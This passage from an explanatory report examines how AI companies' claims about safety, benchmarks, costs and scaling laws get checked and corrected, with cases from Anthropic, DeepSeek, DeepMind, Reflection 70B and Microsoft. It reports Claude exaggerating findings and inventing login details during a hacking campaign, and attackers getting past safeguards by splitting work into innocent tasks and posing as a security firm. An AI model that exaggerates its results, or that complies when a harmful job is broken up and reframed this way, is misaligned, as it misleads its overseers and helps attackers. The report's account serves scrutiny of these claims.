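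With so few benchmarks, the study could have missed a moderate link between influence and code quality. Prominent authors may also design better questions, which a program that checks coding style wouldn't detect. Still, the results are another case in which attention seems to follow a well-known name more closely than the quality of the work.

Chu and colleagues also found that only 6% of the benchmarks came with ethical guidance, although many include harmful material. Anyone can download the files for JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, which include 1,803 model responses to jailbreak attacks.

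### Reasons to play danger down, and to play it up

A company that finds a serious danger in its own model may have to delay the release or pay for stronger safeguards, so it has a reason to understate risk. McCaslin and colleagues cite examples of this from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated diesel emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it.

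Unlike either of those companies, an AI company can sometimes sell more by making its product look dangerous. A model that can break into computers can also write and repair complicated software. Baack and colleagues make this point about GPQA Diamond, where a high score can suggest that a model has outgrown human supervision, which is both alarming and impressive. Some critics add that established companies benefit from warnings about danger because they can afford regulation that smaller competitors can't.

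Both motives could apply to the same document. In November 2025 Anthropic reported disrupting a spying campaign by a group that it believed, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. According to Anthropic, the attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security company test its defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

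Many security specialists objected that these claims came with little evidence. Companies that report attacks normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files that the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none. It also didn't explain how it had measured the AI's share of the work, which could vary a great deal depending on whether one counts commands, hours or decisions. Some critics called the report marketing. Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's stated speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

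There were good reasons to withhold some of the evidence. Full transcripts could have instructed other attackers and shown them how Anthropic detects misuse. Naming the victims could have harmed them. The attackers had also relied mostly on widely available hacking tools, so a list of files might have helped defenders less than usual. These reasons apply much less to internet addresses, and hardly at all to explaining how Anthropic arrived at its 80% to 90% figure.

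The report's content doesn't settle the question of motive. Anthropic admitted that spies had got past its safeguards and that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, which reflected badly on the company. But the headline claim was that its product could carry out most of a state-sponsored hacking operation. The attack itself is easier to believe than the percentage. Anthropic said it had informed the authorities and the affected organisations, but it didn't publish a statement from any of them confirming its account. Such a statement, which McCaslin and colleagues recommend for weapons tests, would have answered much of the criticism without helping attackers.

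### Tests by governments and competitors

Government institutes can check some safety claims directly. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In December 2024 the US institute published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Such tests mostly depend on companies agreeing to give access, and evaluators may have little time before a launch.

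Governments have interests too. In September 2025 the American institute reported that, under a common jailbreak, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The institute belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American technology. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so researchers elsewhere can repeat the test, which they could not do with a closed company's unreleased model.

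In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most of its tests of misconduct, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one hallucination test, which kept their errors down. Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes the exercise more credible. But each chose its own tests, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

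Outside evaluators can do more if companies share the details of their internal tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists what companies could share, from a short list of safeguards to complete internal reports and transcripts. Transcripts let an evaluator confirm a result or notice a misleading method. Because transcripts may also contain hazardous information, the proposal includes removing sensitive passages and restricting who can read the riskiest reports.

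### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, including whether each had published its risk tests and named its model's outside evaluators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

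Part of the fall came from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the questions, kept only nine unchanged, and made some of the others stricter. They also added new companies. Companies that send in reports on their own practices tend to score higher, and the number doing so fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, and Anthropic five.

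Most companies published some safety tests, but the researchers judged that these were of little use to outsiders. Companies rarely gave enough detail for anyone to repeat a test, only some allowed outside evaluation before release, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

The index measures openness, and a company can be very open about an unsafe model. To earn the index's point for repeatable risk tests, a company must publish the code and prompts, which may be unwise for a test about biological weapons. STREAM handles this problem better by accepting a statement from an independent body that has seen the details.

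### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

Some of this reporting is now compulsory. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Before releasing such a model, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, normally including work by independent evaluators. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties.

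Most of this information goes to officials. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risks, so outside researchers may learn little more than before. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on their index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The Code probably didn't cause the difference, because the study assessed the companies' main models as of May 2025, before the final Code existed.

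California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires more to be public. Anthropic said the law made compulsory the kind of transparency that it and some competitors had already adopted voluntarily. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish summaries and results of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a powerful new model, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card, so a document they used to publish voluntarily can now fulfill a legal duty, but the law doesn't set a standard for it as detailed as STREAM.

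Companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains, review it every year. The framework has to cover how the company uses independent assessors. But the law doesn't require independent audits, according to the security company ObjectSecurity, and developers can largely choose their own tests and standards. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, makes a similar complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025): the state can hold companies to their promises, but it has no systematic way to find out whether they keep them, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

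The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed this duty before the bill passed by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

SB 53 did badly in its first big test. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers the gap a mistake. The gap may be partly due to the law's narrow definitions, since a computer break-in can be serious without injuring anyone.

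By October 2026 New York and Illinois had followed California anyway, enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defends this approach. It argues that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules yet, so it makes sense to let companies design their own safety practices, require them to publish the evidence, and give officials the power to check it. Some of the people behind the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports.

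Singer and colleagues accept that the checking is still weak. They want California to build up the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first yearly summary of incidents, which will combine reports and leave out names, is not due until 2027. Until then, people outside government will still learn about most incidents from the companies or the press.

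## How have mistaken readings of company claims spread and been corrected?

Some mistaken beliefs have come from errors in what companies published, and others from readers misunderstanding correct claims. Outsiders caught some of these mistakes within days, but an influential one about how to train language models lasted more than two years.

### How big should a model be?

A company that trains a large language model has to decide how to use a limited amount of computing. A training run needs roughly

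C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. If C is fixed, a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as much text. Companies can seldom afford to train their largest model twice, so researchers train many small models and extrapolate. They call the resulting formulas scaling laws.

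Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a preprint mainly by OpenAI staff, studied models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best amount of text in proportion to C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind preprint, put both exponents at about 0.5. With 100 times more computing, the two rules give very different advice:

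| Rule | Increase in model size | Increase in training text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times | 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 100^0.5 = 10 times | 100^0.5 = 10 times |

Developers built models much as OpenAI's law advised. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and the largest comparable model had 530 billion by early 2022, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

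The rule was easy to believe because errors fell along smooth curves as models grew, and the larger models did perform better. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60.0% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, which was trained on about the same amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and the paper's caveats were much harder to remember. They had no solid theory to explain the laws, so they couldn't tell when to trust them, and they calculated that their trends would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters.

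DeepMind tested the rule by training over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, then one large model called Chinchilla. Chinchilla took about as much computing to train as Gopher but had only 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 points more than Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Its smaller size also meant it took less computing to run. DeepMind had also slightly changed the training algorithm and the mix of text, but these changes are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

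The correction had taken 26 months. Few organisations could have afforded to train a model of Chinchilla's size to settle the question.

### Mistakes in the correction

DeepMind's researchers correctly concluded that OpenAI's rule was inaccurate, but they seem to have misidentified the main reason. They suggested that OpenAI had used an unsuitable schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced OpenAI's result, then altered the method one change at a time and calculated the exponent for model size after each change.

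| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's original method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computing done in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate schedule to each run, as DeepMind suggested | 0.57 |
| Tuning other settings for each model size, without DeepMind's schedule | 0.50 |

These figures are for one of two text datasets, and the other gave similar results. The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI got 0.73 by adjusting its original figure of 0.88 to account for the settings it used with small models.

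Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the difference to a similar cause. OpenAI had not counted the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song trained five models with under 5 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters, and 0.74 when they left those out. A university laboratory could have found the flaw with this experiment in 2020, although proving that a different rule produced a better large model took a company's budget.

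DeepMind's own paper also contained an error. It had estimated the best balance of model size and text in three ways, the third of which was to fit this formula to the results of its training runs:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

In DeepMind's formula, E is the error that no model can avoid. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat DeepMind's fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper by reading the position and colour of each dot.

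DeepMind's published formula fit these points badly. It also implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. The confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

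One cause was that DeepMind had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the third term by about 13% for a typical amount of text. The unrounded numbers had been available all along in comments in the source files that DeepMind's researchers uploaded to arXiv. The other cause was that DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it found the best values. The researchers confirmed this soon after the first version of the replication appeared.

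The corrected fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, so Chinchilla's main conclusion held. But the error went uncorrected for 25 months, almost as long as OpenAI's error, even though checking it took only the published chart and a modest amount of computing. Readers had little reason to look closely, since the other two methods agreed with each other and Chinchilla worked well. The error probably most affected people who used the formula's exact numbers, for example in theories of why scaling laws exist.

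Later checks have mostly been reassuring. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper did not match the standard formula for any of its 50 listed models, and were off by as much as 15.2%. Recalculating with other counts barely changed the results. However, a March 2026 preprint cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports systematic biases in DeepMind's second method. More broadly, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers often left out details needed to repeat the work.

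Nobody seems to have estimated how much compute the field wasted by following OpenAI's rule. Pearce and Song refer to "vast amounts of compute" used inefficiently, without giving a figure. Under the corrected formula, a model with Chinchilla's proportions could have matched Gopher's predicted error with about half of Gopher's compute. This estimate is rough, because the formula comes from models much smaller than Gopher.

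The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter can itself mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is best only for minimizing training error within a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less per use.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the small AI writing company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, which he called "the world's top open-source model". It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with further training meant to help it notice and correct its own mistakes. Shumer also claimed that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested", as Davison recounts in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

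Shumer had posted a chart of high scores and said that he had checked the training data for leaked test questions. The idea behind the model was also reasonable, and within days OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024), a VentureBeat article, reported the scores. *Replit Agent builds and deploys applications using natural language prompts*, an issue of a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, repeated the claim that the model beat other open models on several benchmarks. The model became popular on Hugging Face, and visitors overwhelmed its demonstration site. But there was no technical report yet, because Shumer had promised one only with a larger model the following week.

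Anyone with suitable hardware could download Reflection 70B and test it, and outsiders who soon did so could not reproduce the scores. One tester who used the recommended prompt found that it performed about as well as the Llama model it was built on. On 9 September VentureBeat added a warning to the top of its article. Shumer's team first blamed a faulty upload, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*. On 10 September he wrote, "I got ahead of myself. I am sorry."

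Finding the cause took nearly a month. The training data had come from a company called Glaive, in which Shumer had invested what he called a small amount, though he disclosed this only later. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem that blamed a bug in the test code. The bug had mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some of the scores, including those on two maths benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. He also released the model, its training data and the code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists both sets of scores:

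| Benchmark | At launch (%) | In the post-mortem (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.9 | +1.0 |
| GPQA | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval | 91.0 | 89.0 | −2.0 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.2 | −4.0 |
| IFEval | 90.1 | 87.6 | −2.5 |

The new scores came from someone with a stake in the model, and they didn't convince everyone. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had hosted Reflection 70B, pointed out that at least four scores had changed, although Chaudhary claimed he had reproduced all but two. Some users had also suspected that the online version was secretly passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Chaudhary denied this and said he could reproduce some of the odd answers with his own model. A Reddit user objected that a month was long enough to train a new model to give those answers.

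Outsiders showed within days that the claim was unreliable, but never settled whether the cause was carelessness or fraud. The direct harm was fairly small, mainly volunteers' lost time and a few days of misleading coverage. Chaudhary acknowledged that such episodes damage trust in open-source AI.

In early 2026 another developer, IQuestLab, corrected an inflated score for its open coding model. IQuestLab, the AI arm of a Chinese hedge fund, had reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which would have put the model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 77.2%. But the test files included later versions of the projects, in which the model could look up the fixes, according to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on a small website. IQuestLab ran the test again and published a corrected score of 76.2%. Epoch AI avoids this problem by deleting all project history after the date of each bug report,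 according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The correction doesn't seem to have deterred readers. An article also titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*, on another small site, says the model's technical report has 1,380 upvotes on Daily Papers. That is about twice the highest count Du and colleagues found on Daily Papers, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or incomplete.

### The $5.6 million model

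DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training its V3 model was plausible, but many readers misunderstood it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of GPU hours used in training, where one GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour, and converts them to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
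| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek explained directly after the total that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leave out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The calculation also covers only chip time, so it excludes salaries. The chip cost is itself notional, since DeepSeek described the 2,048 chips as its own cluster and would have had to buy or lease them whatever the hourly price.

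DeepSeek made the misreading easier by calling the sum its "total training costs". The caption of its table mentions the $2 rental price but not the exclusions, so anyone who copied only the table or the headline number would have left out the warning about them.

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, compares DeepSeek's $5.6 million with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 far more cost-efficient. The passage does not mention the costs DeepSeek had left out of its figure. The GPT-4 estimate may cover a different set of costs, so the ratio is not very informative.

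Comparing the final training runs is fairer and still favours DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sets V3's 2.79 million GPU hours beside 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on better chips and had similar or worse results. Some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) found them plausible. It uses standard formulas, including the Chinchilla ratio, to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model like V3. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing. This check relies on DeepSeek's description of the model, so it can show that the report is consistent but not that every detail is true.

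Other readers have made the opposite mistake. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research assistants, includes an AI fact-checker's verdict on a sentence about V3. The fact-checker correctly found that the sentence overstated the GPU hours a thousandfold, but it wrongly described the $5.6 million as an outside estimate that was not in DeepSeek's paper. The figure is in the paper's first table. The human reviewers marked the verdict as correct, which was fair to its conclusion but left this error uncorrected.

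It is hard to say how much the misreading affected share prices. Nvidia's shares fell sharply in late January 2025 as investors reacted to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, so the cost figure was only one of several possible reasons. Investors can act on a company's research before anyone has checked it. In March 2026 Google published a blog post about a method that reduces the memory AI models need. Within hours, shares in the memory makers Micron, Western Digital and SanDisk had fallen by 3% to 5.7%, according to The Next Web's *Google's new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026).

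### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, withdrew it, and republished it a few hours later with different scores. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared an internet archive's saved copies of the page. By the next evening, several figures had changed again.

| Figure | First version | Later that afternoon | Next evening |
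|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, while its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to nearly 20, then settled at about 15. A reader who saw the page only that afternoon would have overestimated the gap.

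OpenAI said most scores vary by a few points from run to run and that it had made the changes so that the figures were its best estimates. It wouldn't say why it had withdrawn the post, except that the scores weren't the reason. The changes did not all favour Astra. On a healthcare benchmark, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models, one from 56.6% to 58.1% and the other from 54.5% to 56.4%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are normal because test conditions are often still shifting shortly before a launch. He wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

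The archived copies showed the changes but not which figure was right. Outsiders couldn't run the hallucination test because it was OpenAI's own. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the test.

Outsiders had more information about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the independent ARC Prize Foundation. OpenAI announced a score of 99.99%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation measured 99.9% with OpenAI's harness but only 62.7% with its own. As with o3 on FrontierMath, each figure may be accurate for the setup that produced it, but the announcement led with the higher one.

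### Why some corrections took longer

The cost of checking a claim explains some of the differences between these cases, but not all of them.

| Claim | Published | Challenged or corrected | What a checker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scaling rule | January 2020 | March 2022 | Many training runs, and a very large model to settle the matter |
| DeepMind's third fit | March 2022 | April 2024 | A published chart and modest computing |
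| Reflection 70B's scores | 5 September 2024 | By 9 September 2024 | The downloadable model and chips to run it |
| DeepSeek-V3's cost | December 2024 | The same report stated the exclusions | The paragraph below the table |
| Astra's launch scores | 3 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Archived copies of the page |

DeepMind's fit was easy to check, but nobody challenged it for two years. People probably checked Reflection 70B quickly because a small company had claimed its model beat those of much larger companies, and because many people were trying it. The model's popularity spread the false scores but also attracted the testers who exposed them. A technical detail in a respected laboratory's paper, such as DeepMind's fit, attracts less suspicion and fewer people to check it.

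Responsibility for these errors also varied. DeepMind made the error in its fit, and Reflection 70B's makers made the errors in its scores. Readers were mostly to blame for misreading DeepSeek's cost, though a clearer table would have helped them. The problem with OpenAI's scaling rule came partly from a measurement mistake and partly from developers relying on the rule at sizes far larger than the researchers had tested.

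Corrections don't reach everyone who saw the original claim. VentureBeat put its warning about Reflection 70B at the top of the original story, where later readers would see it. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter covered the dispute in a later issue, *OpenAI's o1 models recognize and fix mistakes*, which people who find the earlier issue may never open. Admissions by companies can take longer. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini.

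## What does peer review change in a company's claims?

Outsiders corrected most of these claims only after readers had begun to rely on them. Peer reviewers try to catch mistakes earlier. It is usually hard to see what they change in a company's claims, because few companies submit their main work for review. But DeepSeek and Microsoft each posted a preprint and later published the same work in a leading journal, so readers can compare the versions.

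### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek posted its preprint on R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published the reviewed paper on 17 September. The company had trained the model to solve maths and coding problems mainly by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers instead of showing it solutions written by people. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a news story that first ran in *Nature*, called R1 probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Some older models had been reviewed, including GPT-3, whose paper won an award at NeurIPS in 2020, but none of R1's main competitors had.

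According to the story, DeepSeek responded to the referees by adding detail about its training data and the model's safety, and by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human. Most of the detail is in a long supplement to the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

There, DeepSeek reports using 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic questions and 66,000 general questions for reinforcement learning. It names the sources of some material, such as 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces. One inconsistency remained after review, because the table gives 17,000 as the total for programming, while the text lists 8,000 bug-fixing problems in addition to 17,000 contest problems.

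DeepSeek also explains how it tried to keep test questions out of the training data. It deleted any passage that shared a ten-word sequence with a benchmark's questions or answers, which removed about six million texts in maths alone. It concedes that this filter misses paraphrases, so benchmarks from before 2024 may still be contaminated. Epoch AI's own test closely matched DeepSeek's score on one of these, GPQA Diamond, but couldn't detect memorised answers, so the company's admission is a new warning to readers.

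At least some of the safety results date from after the preprint, because DeepSeek took several competitors' scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025. It tested R1 on six public benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of its own in Chinese and English. It reported results with and without the filter that its online service adds to the model. When a user's question contains certain keywords, the filter uses another DeepSeek model, V3, to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

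| Test | R1 with the filter | R1 alone | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six safety benchmarks (higher is safer) | 95.0% | 85.9% | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| HarmBench, one of the six (higher is safer) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions (lower is safer) | 8.5% | 25.2% | 10.7% | 22.0% |

DeepSeek concluded that R1 was about as safe as other leading models, which is true only with the filter. Without it, R1 had the lowest average safety score in the comparison. DeepSeek blamed the poor HarmBench score mainly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter, and DeepSeek advises developers to add a similar one. Hugging Face had recorded 10.9 million downloads by the time the paper came out. These figures are unflattering, but they are more useful to a developer than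 a single average would have been.

The wording changed less. DeepSeek now warns that R1's first-person reasoning may win "unwarranted trust", and says that the style comes from its engineers' choices and doesn't show human-like intelligence. But it still counts words such as "wait" and "mistake" in the model's output and treats their increase during training as growing reflection. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, an earlier version of the model, for the final answer, so a correct answer received the same reward however many wrong turns came before it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, therefore still doubts that the text before an answer shows how the model reached it, as Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

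The supplement also gave the cost of training R1 for the first time. DeepSeek multiplied 147,000 GPU hours by a rental price of $2 per hour to get $294,000. This leaves out the V3 base model that R1 was built on, which accounts for most of the roughly $5.6 million DeepSeek had reported for V3. The two reported figures add up to nearly $5.9 million. Scientific American's subheading says that DeepSeek made R1 "for $300,000", although the article mentions the other $6 million or so. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* both put the smaller number in their headlines, though The Decoder pointed out the omission. Peer review got DeepSeek's figure into the scientific record but didn't prevent the kind of misreading that had followed the V3 report.

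During review, DeepSeek also responded to a suspicion at OpenAI that R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers denied having copied any reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Nobody could check the denial directly, because DeepSeek did not publish the data. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, relied on indirect evidence from other laboratories, whose results with DeepSeek's method suggested that it worked well enough without copying. Those laboratories could try the method because DeepSeek had released the model and described the method in January.

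By September, many researchers had formed their views of R1. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature*'s reporter that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on it in some way. Peer review gave those researchers a better account of a model they were already using.

### A critic of the reviewed paper

Some months later, a researcher in AI governance published a critique of the paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and summarised it in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The critic had read all 83 pages of the supplement and objected that DeepSeek says how much data it used but not exactly where the data came from, how it collected them, or whether they raise problems of bias or copyright. The critic also objected that the safety tests are static, whereas real attackers adapt, and that DeepSeek never discusses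 who is responsible when the model produces something harmful.

The first objection is mostly right. DeepSeek names a few sources, but describes the base model's huge text collection only as web pages and e-books. DeepSeek did test R1's safety against jailbreaks, but built those tests from its own fixed list of questions, so the criticism still applies. Responsibility is important, but it is more a matter for lawmakers than for a paper about training methods. The critique also questions the paper's claims of innovation and low cost, and the review process itself.

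### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and decide which tests to order. In a June 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, a doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient and has to ask for everything else.

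Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* reported that the system was right in 80% of cases, compared with 20% for doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported 85%, the result for the system's most accurate setting, and said the 21 doctors were all American or British. However, the doctors were at a disadvantage because they worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, as Microsoft AI disclosed in its announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. Some restriction was arguably justified, since the journal had already published the cases and a doctor with a search engine might have found the answers.

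The reviewed study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI gave the main results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). This time, the doctors had reference materials for the hard cases.

| | Preprint, hard cases | *Science*, hard cases | *Science*, typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 80%, or 85% at its most accurate | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors | 20% | 36% | 47% |
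| System's score divided by doctors' | 4.0 to 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The system scored about the same in the preprint and the peer-reviewed version, but the doctors did much better in the reviewed version. Microsoft had advertised the system as four times as accurate as doctors, while the reviewed figures support a little over twice as accurate on very hard cases and less than that on ordinary ones. This is still a large lead, but someone who read only the preprint would overestimate it.

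The fairer comparison can't be credited to reviewers alone. Sixteen months passed between the two versions, and the preprint had public critics from the start. The Stack asked in 2025 whether the system was good only at "finding zebras", a medical nickname for rare diseases, and the emergency cases in *Science* help to answer that question. Microsoft had disclosed the restriction on the doctors and may have planned a second study anyway. The doctors and the underlying language model may also have changed, so the reference materials may not explain all of the rise from 20% to 36%. Separating these causes would require the referees' comments and a test of the same group of doctors with and without the materials.

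### How much depends on the choice of reviewers

Conference reviewers have a few weeks to judge several papers. The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much the outcome depends on who reviews a paper. In 2014 they gave 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*).

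These percentages look low because both committees rejected most papers. Suppose each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers, and the two disagree on a share *d*. The proportion of one committee's accepted papers that the other would reject is

d ÷ (2a)

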